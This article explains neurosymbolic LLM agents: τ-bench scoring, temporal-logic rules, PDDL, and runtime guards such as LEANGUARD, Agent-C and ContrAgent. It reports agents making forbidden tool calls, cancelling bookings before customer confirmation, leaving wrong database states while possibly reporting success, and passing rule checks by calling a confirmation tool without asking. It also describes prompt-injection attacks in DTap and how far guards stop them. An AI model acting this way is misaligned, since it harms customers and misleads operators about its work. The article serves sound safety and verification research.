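# Neurosymbolic LLM agents, from enforcing symbolic rules to learning them from interaction

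## LLM agents, symbolic rules and how the two are joined

A neurosymbolic agent is a program that combines a large language model (LLM) with explicit symbols. The LLM, a neural network that produces text, takes a request in ordinary language and proposes what to do. The symbols are logical rules, automata or short programs with an exact meaning, so a computer can check whether a given action complies with them. Engineers combine the two because each provides something the other lacks. An LLM can interpret an informal request such as "get me out of the Tuesday flight", but there is no proof of how it will behave. A rule checker gives the same result every time it checks the same action, but it can only check conditions that someone has expressed in its vocabulary.

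The neural and symbolic parts of these agents come from separate traditions. Symbolic AI, which dominated research before the 1990s, manipulated logic and rules to imitate human problem solving. It scaled badly and handled noisy raw input poorly (Yang, Shao and colleagues, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Neural networks learn from data instead, and by the 1990s some researchers were holding workshops on combining the two approaches. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik's KBANN system inserted logical rules into a neural network and then extracted rules from it. AlphaGo, a Go program from 2016, used neural networks to guide a symbolic tree search. In LLM+P (2023), a language model translates a planning problem into a formal language, and a conventional planner then solves it. Most of these systems played games or solved problems on paper, but an LLM agent can issue a refund or cancel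 a flight, and some of its actions are hard to undo.

### The agent loop

An LLM agent works in a loop. The program around the model gives it a text containing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function, such as `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. The program runs the function and adds the result, called an observation, to the text, and the model responds again. The ordered record of actions and results is the agent's trace.

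In this basic form, the model decides everything. The program around it checks that each tool call has the right format and then runs it.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. It comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that change the database and seven that do not. It also receives a policy document that states the airline's rules in ordinary language. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

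One of those rules requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before changing any booking. Another allows it to cancel a trip only if the customer has flown no part of it; otherwise it must transfer the customer to a human.

The tools enforce some of the rules in the policy document and leave the rest to the agent. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. For the conditions on cancelling (time since booking, cabin class, insurance), the document contains the warning "The API [the set of tools] does not check these for the agent". Yao and colleagues left this gap on purpose, to give the agent freedom similar to that of real agents.

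At the end of a conversation, a program compares the database with the single correct outcome and checks the agent's messages for required information. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. This is quick and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the rules by processing a return without asking the customer for confirmation and still score 1.

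The metric pass^k measures consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the number of ways to pick *k* successes divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* trials. These estimates are then averaged over tasks. Four successes in five trials give 4/5 = 0.8 for *k* = 1 and 6/10 = 0.6 for *k* = 2. In 2024 the best model, gpt-4o, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

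The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can switch on roaming for a phone line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through it. Success fell by about 20 points when models had to guide a customer in this way instead of operating every tool themselves.

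Faulty tasks and mistakes by the simulated customers make scores on these tests less reliable. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty, with wrong answer keys and contradictory rules among the causes. Barres and colleagues found at least one mistake by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline conversations they checked, and in 13% the mistake made the task impossible. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes many corrections, though *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, still reports invalid tasks. Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare, but they have clearly risen overall. The best airline score in 2024 was 35%, and Sierra now reports that frontier models routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

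### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and the program around it picks from those. Writing "get an explicit yes before cancelling" into the prompt makes continuations that follow the rule more probable, but ones that break it remain possible. Nothing in the basic agent loop checks the proposed tool call against the rule before the tool runs. Developers nonetheless usually describe the workflow in the prompt and expect the agent to follow it, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026).

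Putting rules in the prompt helps, but it does not guarantee that an agent will follow them. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the prompt, gpt-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so the model had been using it. The weager gpt-3.5 barely changed (10.8% to 9.6%), presumably because it could not apply such complicated rules. Among the eleven more recent agents in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty tasks, compliance scores run from 0.78 to 0.99. Even an agent that obeyed the rules in 99 out of 100 conversations would break one in about 100 of every 10,000, and the operator would not know in advance in which conversations this would happen.

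The operator might not know about a failure afterwards either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks with a small model, gpt-4o-mini. In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had returned an error, and the agent might well report success. By contrast, a cancellation tool in the retail tasks checks that the order is still pending, so a forbidden call fails with an error and the agent can try something else.

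Stronger models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Reddy and colleagues placed four small checking programs in front of the tools used by the larger gpt-5.2, and at least one program rejected a call in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those rejections may be false alarms, since their audit found that one of the programs was right only 5% of the time. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports similar evidence for compact models, with unguarded agents executing at least 33 forbidden calls on τ²-bench.

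### The two rules as formulas

To check a rule by machine, someone first has to break it into predicates, which are named statements that are either true or false at a given step. For a reservation *r*, three are enough:

- `cancel(r)`: the agent calls the cancellation tool on *r* at this step;
- `confirmed(r)`: the customer says yes to cancelling *r* at this step;
- `flown(r)`: the customer has already used at least one flight in *r*.

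A program must also be able to find out which of these predicates are true. The link between a predicate and the thing it stands for is called its grounding. The program can read `cancel(r)` from the tool call and `flown(r)` from the database. For `confirmed(r)`, something has to read the customer's words and decide whether "fine, but what about my refund?" counts as a yes. If a predicate is grounded wrongly, exact logic in later steps does not correct the mistake.

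The rule about flown trips concerns a single moment, requiring `flown(r)` to be false whenever `cancel(r)` is true. The confirmation rule concerns order, which is usually expressed in linear temporal logic, introduced by Amir Pnueli in 1977 for verifying programs. The original version describes infinite traces, but conversations end, so agent researchers mostly use the version for finite traces.

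Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, a paper about a computer game that teaches this logic, give compact definitions. A trace is a sequence of steps, and each step is the set of predicates true at that moment. Standing at step *i*:

- "always A" is true if A holds at every step from *i* to the last;
- "eventually A" is true if A holds at some step from *i* to the last;
- "once A" is true if A held at some step from the first up to and including *i*.

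The airline's rules then become two formulas, with the arrow meaning "if … then":

```
always ( cancel(r) → once confirmed(r) )
always ( cancel(r) → not flown(r) )
```

The confirmation rule should strictly use "once before", which requires a yes at an earlier step. "Once" also includes the present step, but this makes no difference here because the customer's yes and the agent's tool call can never fall in the same step. The two traces below each have four steps and involve a trip that nobody has flown yet.

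| Step | Obeying trace | once confirmed(r) | Violating trace | once confirmed(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | agent looks up *r* | false | agent looks up *r* | false |
| 1 | agent lists details, asks for a yes | false | agent lists details, asks for a yes | false |
| 2 | customer confirms | true | agent cancels *r* | false |
| 3 | agent cancels *r* | true | customer confirms | true |

In the obeying trace, `cancel(r)` is true only at step 3, where "once confirmed(r)" is also true because of step 2. At the other steps `cancel(r)` is false, so the conditional holds automatically. The whole formula is true because the conditional holds at every step. In the violating trace, the agent cancels at step 2, before the customer has agreed. The conditional is false at that step, which makes the "always" formula false even though the customer agrees a moment later.

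"Eventually confirmed(r)" and "eventually cancel(r)" are both true at step 0 of each trace. These formulas don't depend on the order of the two events. A score based only on the final database doesn't either, because that database is identical in both cases. Both traces obey the second rule because `flown(r)` is false throughout. If the customer had already taken the outbound flight, both would break it, whether or not the customer had confirmed.

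A program can apply the confirmation rule without rereading the trace at each step by running a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Three states are enough here: *no yes yet*, *yes received* and *rule broken*. A confirmation moves the machine from the first state to the second, and a cancellation in the first state moves it to the third, where it stays. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) explains that automata can express everything the finite-trace logic can, and also some patterns it cannot, such as a trace having an even number of steps.

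Rules about the past suit a checker that has to decide before an action runs, because all the evidence is already in the trace. But with a rule such as "the agent must eventually tell the customer when the refund will arrive", the checker can't tell that the rule has been broken until the conversation is over, and there is no single tool call to block.

If the customer says yes and then "wait, no", `once confirmed(r)` stays true, so the confirmation formula still allows the cancellation. Bisping and colleagues also define "since", which helps here. "A since B" is true if B held at some step and A has held at every step after it. With a further predicate, `withdrawn(r)`, the condition on cancelling becomes `(not withdrawn(r)) since confirmed(r)`. Alternatively, "once" could look back over only part of the trace, for example from the customer's latest message onwards.

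### Actions with preconditions and effects

Temporal logic describes which traces are acceptable. To plan, an agent also needs to know what its actions do. An action model gives this in two parts: the preconditions, which must be true before the action, and the effects, which are the facts it changes. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Cancelling a reservation might look like this:

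```
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (and (booked ?r) (agreed ?r) (not (flown ?r)))
  :effect (and (cancelled ?r) (not (booked ?r))))
```

The question mark marks a variable, which the planner can replace with any reservation. The action is available if the customer has a booking, has agreed to cancel it and has not flown. It adds the fact `cancelled` and deletes `booked`. Everything the effects do not mention stays as it was. De Giacomo and Vardi write this convention out as a separate temporal formula, the frame axiom. Unlike `confirmed` above, which is true only at the step where the customer says yes, `agreed` remains in the state until some action deletes it. Planning descriptions have to store the past in this way because a precondition is checked only against the present state.

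Given a starting state, a goal and a set of such actions, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If `agreed` is false at the start, the planner has to add an earlier action that makes it true, in this case asking the customer. The basic form of PDDL treats that effect as certain, although a real customer may say no.

Translating ordinary language into a correct description is also hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

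The precondition above also combines two kinds of condition. The airline's tool requires little more than that the reservation exists. As Reddy and colleagues describe such tools, it will mark the trip as cancelled whatever the policy document contains. A model of what the tool *does* would therefore omit `agreed` and `flown` from the precondition, while the longer version describes what the agent *may* do. PDDL has no separate notation for the two, so a reader of the code cannot tell which one the author meant.

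### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. Its behaviour policy is how it chooses actions, which for an LLM agent is determined by the model's probabilities. After an attempt, the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results, and training makes the choices that lead to high rewards more probable. The agent usually works under partial observability, meaning that it sees only part of the situation. Barres and colleagues describe τ²-bench in these terms. The full state includes the airline's or phone company's database, the condition of the customer's phone and the conversation history. The agent observes only the results of its own tool calls and what the customer writes, and the reward, between 0 and 1, depends on the state.

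A single reward at the end does little to show which action was the mistake. It also reinforces only the behaviour it measures. If developers trained an agent on τ-bench's score alone, the two traces in the table would earn the same reward, so training would not favour asking first.

### Where symbols can act on an agent

Developers can attach symbolic rules to an agent at four places, and what they can promise afterwards depends on the place.

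The most direct place to enforce rules is just before an action. In runtime enforcement, a program checks each proposed tool call against a formal policy, a set of rules written in a language with exact meaning, and blocks any call that breaks a rule. In the violating trace, the program would refuse the call at step 2, and the agent could still wait for the customer to say yes. Rombach and colleagues, who work on quality control in pharmaceutical manufacturing, would go further and have a formal model of the process determine which actions are available at each point, so that the agent is never offered a step in the wrong order. They reserve blocking for errors of content, such as a report with the right format but the wrong conclusion. With either method, the protection is only as good as the rules and the grounding of their predicates, but within those limits it does not depend on the language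 model's tendencies.

Developers can also use the rules in training. In a symbolic reward, a program computes all or part of the reward from explicit rules. For example, it could subtract from the reward for every cancellation without a prior yes, which would separate the two traces. A reward machine uses a finite automaton that assigns a reward to each transition, so the agent gets credit for partial progress. Training on these rewards changes the model's probabilities, but no checker screens the agent's tool calls afterward unless someone installs one. The argument about instructions in a prompt therefore applies here too.

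The third place is a world model used for planning, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. It may consist of PDDL actions or an ordinary program. The agent can try out a sequence of steps on the model before changing a real booking. If the model is wrong, the plan may fail, but the agent can learn from the failure by comparing the prediction with the result.

That comparison makes the fourth arrangement possible, in which the agent writes the symbols itself. It acts, looks at the trace, and proposes rules, action models or programs to explain what happened, then revises them when a prediction fails. The result may serve as a world model, so the last two arrangements overlap in practice. This spares people much of the work of writing the symbols by hand. But an agent that learned about cancellations by trying the airline's tool would arrive at the short precondition,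 the one without `agreed` and `flown`. Because the tool returns no error when those conditions are unmet, the agent's rule would always predict the tool's behaviour correctly, and further practice would give the agent no reason to add them.

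## How LEANGUARD checks each tool call against a formal policy

*LEANGUARD*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Case Western Reserve University and UT Austin, describes a runtime enforcement program of the same name. The program's formal policy consists of rules written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that can check proofs of theorems about programs. The rules run as ordinary code, and the developers could prove that this code applies them correctly.

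### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation *r*, and the model responds with a call to the airline's cancellation tool. The model receives the usual tool descriptions and writes the call in the usual format, without writing any Lean code, rules or records of approval. The host program intercepts the call and passes it to LEANGUARD as a request, with no proof of whether the action is permissible.

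An adapter, which is domain-specific code, then collects the evidence. It takes a snapshot of the airline's database, checks that the arguments are valid and derives the facts the rules use, such as who owns *r*. LEANGUARD also keeps a journal of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. If the agent has read a note claiming that the customer already agreed, the model may act on that claim, but the confirmation rule requires a recorded confirmation.

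The host ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the current version of the relevant data and the details the customer saw. A yes to cancelling one reservation therefore cannot authorise cancelling another. The agent can use each confirmation only once, and the customer can revoke it by saying "wait, no" after "yes", as long as the host records the change of mind.

LEANGUARD then evaluates the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". If it allows the call, it writes an entry in the journal before the tool runs and adds the outcome afterwards. If a connection drops during a refund, for example, nobody knows whether the money went out, but the early entry keeps the agent from sending it twice.

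### The admission formula

A policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit marks an action as belonging to an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. LEANGUARD combines all the rules that apply to the proposed call:

```
allow  if and only if
    at least one permit holds
    and every requirement holds
    and no forbid applies
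    and no rule produced an evaluation error
```

If no permit covers a tool, the first condition fails, so LEANGUARD denies the call by default. No permit, however broad, can override a failed requirement. The policies for τ²-bench contain no forbids. Each has one permit for the domain's tools, one rule about argument format, and requirements for everything else.

A simplified airline policy could have a permit for the cancellation tool and two requirements, one for each of the rules about confirmation and flown trips. The formula then gives these decisions:

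| Situation | Permit | Customer confirmed | Trip not flown | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed, nothing flown | true | true | true | no | allow |
| Agent cancels before the customer answers | true | false | true | no | deny |
| Customer confirmed, outbound flight flown | true | true | false | no | deny |
| Customer confirmed, flight record missing | true | true | unknown | yes | deny |

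The real airline policy has 14 rules. Among other things, they require that the agent has identified the customer and looked up the reservation, and that the reservation belongs to that customer.

The last row of the table shows fail-closed evaluation, in which missing evidence leads to denial. If the program treated a missing flight record as "`flown(r)` is false", then "not `flown(r)`" would be true, and the program would authorise the cancellation without evidence. An "or" can also hide a failure, because only one side needs to be true. LEANGUARD keeps errors separate from false values and admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error. As a result, technical faults also stop calls. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because of how the adapter handled prices.

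### Rules about earlier events

LEANGUARD has the operators ONCE, SINCE and PREVIOUS for rules about the past, such as the confirmation rule. ONCE and SINCE work much as they do in the earlier formulas, and PREVIOUS is true if a condition held at the preceding relevant event.

A rule can restrict each operator to a time window, for example to confirmations from the last ten minutes. It can also give the operator a scope, which limits it to events with the same user, conversation or resource. Suppose the agent looks up reservation *r*, then looks up a different reservation, and then tries to cancel *r*. "PREVIOUS: the agent looked up *r*" is false over the whole conversation, because the last event concerned the other reservation, but it is true within the scope of *r*.

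Past-time operators can express the order of events but cannot do arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window, which past-time logic cannot express because it has no numeric aggregation. LEANGUARD does arithmetic inside its predicates, which are ordinary Lean code and can compare a payment with an account balance.

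### What the Lean proof establishes

The program that evaluates the rules could itself contain a bug, so the developers wrote a separate definition of what the rules mean. They used a Lean library for temporal logic from *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025). The library had only future operators, and Vin and Miller listed past-time ones as possible later work. LEANGUARD's developers therefore reversed the history so that the newest event comes first. Moving forward through the reversed trace means moving back in time, so ONCE becomes "eventually", SINCE becomes "until" and PREVIOUS becomes "next". They added time windows and scopes themselves.

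They then proved that, for every possible history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies this definition. The proof covers single formulas and the complete admission decision, including the condition about errors. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the policy, so each call doesn't need a new one. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

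It follows that the agent cannot cause a change that the Lean policy denies, provided that three assumptions hold:

- the adapter reports the state of the database faithfully;
- every tool call with consequences goes through LEANGUARD;
- the Lean rules correctly express what the operator wants.

The theorem would still hold for a policy that omitted an important condition. For τ²-bench, a language model helped draft the rules and people corrected them. The resulting 45 rules for 43 tools take up 583 lines of Lean and cover only the parts of the policy documents that a check on tool calls can enforce.

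The proof also takes the recorded confirmation as given and does not cover how it is produced from the conversation. In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate language model call stood in for a trusted confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's limit on the payment. LEANGUARD could then allow a call that the customer had not agreed to.

### Feedback after a denial

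From a bare denial, the agent learns only that the call did not run. With feedback, LEANGUARD also returns the names of the rules that failed, the supporting evidence and a plain-language hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The list of failed rules comes from the verified evaluation, but the hint is an unverified paraphrase of that list.

Feedback reduced pointless repetition. On τ²-bench, the number of blocked calls across the five models fell from 983 to 719. The agents also recovered more often, meaning they met the missing requirement and then got the same action through. Recovery was still rare, happening 48 times with feedback (9.1% of denied actions) and 34 times without (5.5%). The smallest model recovered five times in either case.

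Recovery seems to help the agent solve the task. The agent solved the task in about three-quarters of the conversations with a recovered action, compared with about 35% of those in which it had an action denied and never recovered. Easier tasks may explain some of this gap, since an agent that can satisfy a rule may also be more likely to finish the rest of the task.

### Proof-guided repair

With feedback, the model has to correct the call itself. LEANGUARD's developers also built a search in which Lean looks for a version of the call that the policy allows and proves that it is allowed.

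Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has already spent 60. The agent proposes to spend 70, which would bring the total to 130, so LEANGUARD denies the call. The search tries other amounts and finds 40, which brings the total to exactly 100. Formally, it looks for new arguments that satisfy two conditions:

```
find x' among the candidate edits such that
    EditOK(x, x')                      the edit preserves the user's intent
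    and the policy allows the call with x'
```

Without the condition EditOK, almost any permissible call could count as a repair. Spending 40 makes sense if the user wants to top up an account by as much as possible, but it is useless if the user wants a ticket that costs 70, and in that case the search should find no repair. Someone has to specify which edits are acceptable for each task, and the proof also depends on that choice.

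The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first for which Lean can complete a proof. The proof applies only to the situation in which Lean found it, so the edited call would still have to pass the normal check.

The developers tested the search on recorded denials, so the agents never received the repairs. Argument values caused 252 of the 1,613 policy denials, and Lean found a proved repair for 88 of these, usually in about 2 milliseconds. Of the 88 repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and the task succeeded in 16 of them. It succeeded in 7 of the other 66 cases.

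Such edits cannot fix most denials. In 534 cases the agent needed a different tool, mainly because telecom agents had tried to operate the customer's phone themselves. In 298 it had skipped an earlier step, and in 185 it lacked the customer's approval. The agent should not have made the remaining 344 calls, because the action was already complete or the policy prohibited it.

### Results on τ²-bench

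The main experiment tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from the retail, airline and telecom domains. Each model attempted every task three times: once without a guard, once with a guard that only denied calls, and once with a guard that also gave feedback.

The unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, while the guarded agents executed none. The developers counted the 33 by replaying the unguarded conversations through the rules. This is a minimum because a replay cannot establish whether the customer had properly confirmed an action. The undercount could be large, since LEANGUARD stopped 338 attempts in the guarded runs to change something without the customer's confirmation.

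The count of zero violations was guaranteed if the software worked, because LEANGUARD runs only the calls its rules allow and the count used the same rules. For a more independent measure, a language model compared the executed calls with the original policy document. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. But this model was also one of the five under test, and it sometimes ignored evidence available to LEANGUARD, such as a record that a phone line was abroad. The guard probably does reduce violations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

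Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with feedback. The drop with bare denials is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the smaller drop with feedback could be due to chance (p = 0.21). With feedback, success fell by 7.9 points in retail but rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other two domains. One retail rule was stricter than the policy document and blocked 158 calls, which may explain part of the loss. Studies of other guards have found conflicting evidence on whether blocking lowers task success, and this experiment can't resolve the conflict because it made only one attempt per task.

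### Attacks and the read-only deployment

The developers also tested LEANGUARD on the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a collection of 50 simulated environments for testing agents under attack. The attacks use prompt injection, which means giving the agent text meant to divert it from its task. The text can be in the request itself (a direct attack) or in something else the agent reads, such as a message or document (an indirect attack).

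Across the seven domains tested, LEANGUARD with feedback reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

| Domain | Benign success, no guard | Benign success, LEANGUARD | Direct attack success, no guard | Direct attack success, LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
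| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| All seven domains | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

The reason is that the developers gave the agent read-only permissions in this deployment. It could read the customer's own records and public data, but it had no authority to change anything and no way to obtain a confirmation, so it could not book a trip or place a trade, whoever asked. Of 1,918 benign cases that agents solved without the guard but failed with it, 810 were first denied because they needed this kind of write. In another 992, all medical, LEANGUARD first denied the patient registration that the rest of the task depended on. Only 103 cases first failed because evidence was missing or could not be interpreted.

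An agent that cannot write can't be tricked into a harmful write, so the zeros for travel and finance are weak evidence of the rules' quality. Telecom kept its benign success because its tasks rarely need writes. None of the domains tested the harder and more realistic case, in which the agent is allowed to make changes and the guard has to separate legitimate changes from those an attacker wants.

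LEANGUARD checks tool calls but not the other text an agent writes, so an attack can still succeed by getting the agent to write something harmful, such as a false statement about a company's policy. All 289 attack episodes that got past LEANGUARD were of this kind. The agent changed nothing through its tools in any of them, and in 158 LEANGUARD had allowed no calls at all.

### Checking while the model writes the call

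LEANGUARD receives a finished tool call, as does an earlier system, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025). An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, if the recipient of a bank transfer is not a family member, the program pauses and asks the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. In tests with simulated household robots, the rules eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Unlike LEANGUARD, AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, so it lets through actions that the rule writers didn't anticipate.

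*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which acts earlier, while the model is generating the call. For example, a rule might require the agent to identify a customer before opening that customer's order. As the model writes a call to open an order, Agent-C reads the tool's name and then each argument. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the trace can still satisfy the rules. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. If the trace can't satisfy the rules, Agent-C deletes the generated text back to the tool's name and has the model try again. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error instead.

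This rewinding requires the model's probabilities for each next piece of text, which commercial providers do not fully expose. For commercial models, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again, which is close to what LEANGUARD does with a bare denial. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, rewinding wasted far less text than prompting again and raised the share of tasks solved within the rules from 36.5% to 42.1%.

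Kamath and colleagues report that, with LEANGUARD, every model they tested on τ-bench complied fully with the policy. The share of retail tasks solved within the rules rose from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen3-32B, and from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure counts a task as failed if the agent broke a rule, so a guard can raise it even when the agent completes no more tasks. AgentSpec reached 84.1% compliance in the same retail test with Qwen3-32B, using rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it.

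Agent-C's full compliance also depends on how it records a customer's approval. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which adds the approval to the trace. An agent could satisfy the formal rule by calling this tool without asking the customer. LEANGUARD's agents cannot create approval records, although the model behind the simulated confirmation screen could still produce an incorrect one.

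*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) tested both positions with the same rules. Its system either blocks a call and returns an explanation, or changes the model's probabilities so that forbidden tool names become impossible and useful ones more likely. The score was how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task. On banking tasks, explanations raised Llama 3.1's score from 0% to 76%, and altered probabilities raised it to 43%. In other domains, explanations sometimes did little for this model, while altered probabilities raised its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Even after altering probabilities, the system checks the finished call again, because two arguments can each be acceptable on their own but break a rule together.

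### Contracts between an agent and its environment

ContrAgent (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*) checks calls at the same point as LEANGUARD but organises its rules as assume-guarantee contracts. The assumption is what the environment must provide, and the guarantee is what the agent must do in return. For example, a contract could assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. If the data is invalid, the failure counts as the environment's rather than the agent's. LEANGUARD's whole proof rests on a general assumption that the evidence is reliable. ContrAgent can write some assumptions of this kind into its rules and monitor them, but it still relies on the host program to report events correctly.

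ContrAgent represents each half of a contract as a finite automaton, which it advances with every event. Suppose the guarantee requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, nothing later in the conversation can undo the violation, so ContrAgent blocks the call. If the guarantee instead requires the agent to send a confirmation after each refund, ContrAgent keeps the obligation open, reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent never sends it. Xiao and colleagues note that FORGE, a monitor whose rules have no temporal operators, cannot require such a follow-up.

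ContrAgent was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. The agent should complete the tasks that the procedure permits and stop those that it forbids. Without guidance, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but stopped only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, it stopped 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and stopped 98% of the forbidden ones. On a weaker Gemini model, prompting stopped only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

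The same automata can also score recorded conversations and find violations that a check of the final database misses. Of the Claude 3.7 conversations that passed τ²-bench's own check, 97–99% contained a message to the customer and a tool call in the same turn, which the policy documents forbid. This is a minor breach compared with an unapproved refund, but a count of violations weights them equally. When Xiao and colleagues left out this rule, the share of tasks that the model completed without a violation in all four attempts rose from 0% to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain. Their library for this test contains 37 rules that a program can check using only the names, arguments and order of tool calls. It omits rules that need facts from the company's database, so it cannot check a condition like `flown(r)` when that information is recorded only in the database.

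## How much of a written policy can become symbolic rules

LEANGUARD and ContrAgent each enforce only part of τ²-bench's policy documents. No program could enforce some of what they leave out, but a program could enforce the rest if it used information that their rules don't. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) sorted each rule in three agent benchmarks to find out how much a program could enforce in principle. They first checked how many benchmarks have such rules.

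### A review of 80 benchmarks

Hong and colleagues found 80 benchmarks from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. In 49 of them (61%), the agent receives no safety rules. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, but its instructions include no rule to put safety before obedience. Another 19 (24%) give only a general goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Together, these 68 benchmarks (85%) state no verifiable requirements. Only seven contain rules that can be checked against a record of the agent's actions, and in two of those seven, each rule applies to a single task. Another five benchmarks gave too little information to classify.

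The missing rules are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Hong and colleagues tried to infer them from benchmarks' expected answers, but these can conflict. CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents on sales and customer records, has one task where the agent should refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, and another where it should answer an almost identical question.

The 85% figure applies to researchers' tests, and companies may well do better. A business with a customer-service department probably has written rules already. All five benchmarks whose rules apply across tasks test agents that have a narrow job and a limited set of tools, and four of the five are set in customer service.

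### How the requirements were sorted

Hong and colleagues next used τ²-bench's airline policy and CAR-bench, a test of in-car voice assistants. They added MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with medical records, to cover a third field. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so language models wrote one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements directly, and an automated hazard analysis added 38 more.

Each sentence of a policy counted as a possible requirement. Many turned out to be out of scope, including 69 of the airline policy's 120 sentences. These only give information, such as what a customer's profile contains, or demand something that the agent's behaviour cannot bring about. Hong and colleagues called a remaining requirement enforceable if program code could apply it by exact reasoning, using one or more of six kinds of guardrail:

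| Guardrail | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep data about other passengers from reaching the agent |
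| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of one the model writes |

They found that these guardrails could enforce about three-quarters of the requirements:

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
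| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks suffice for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control. API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable airline requirements.

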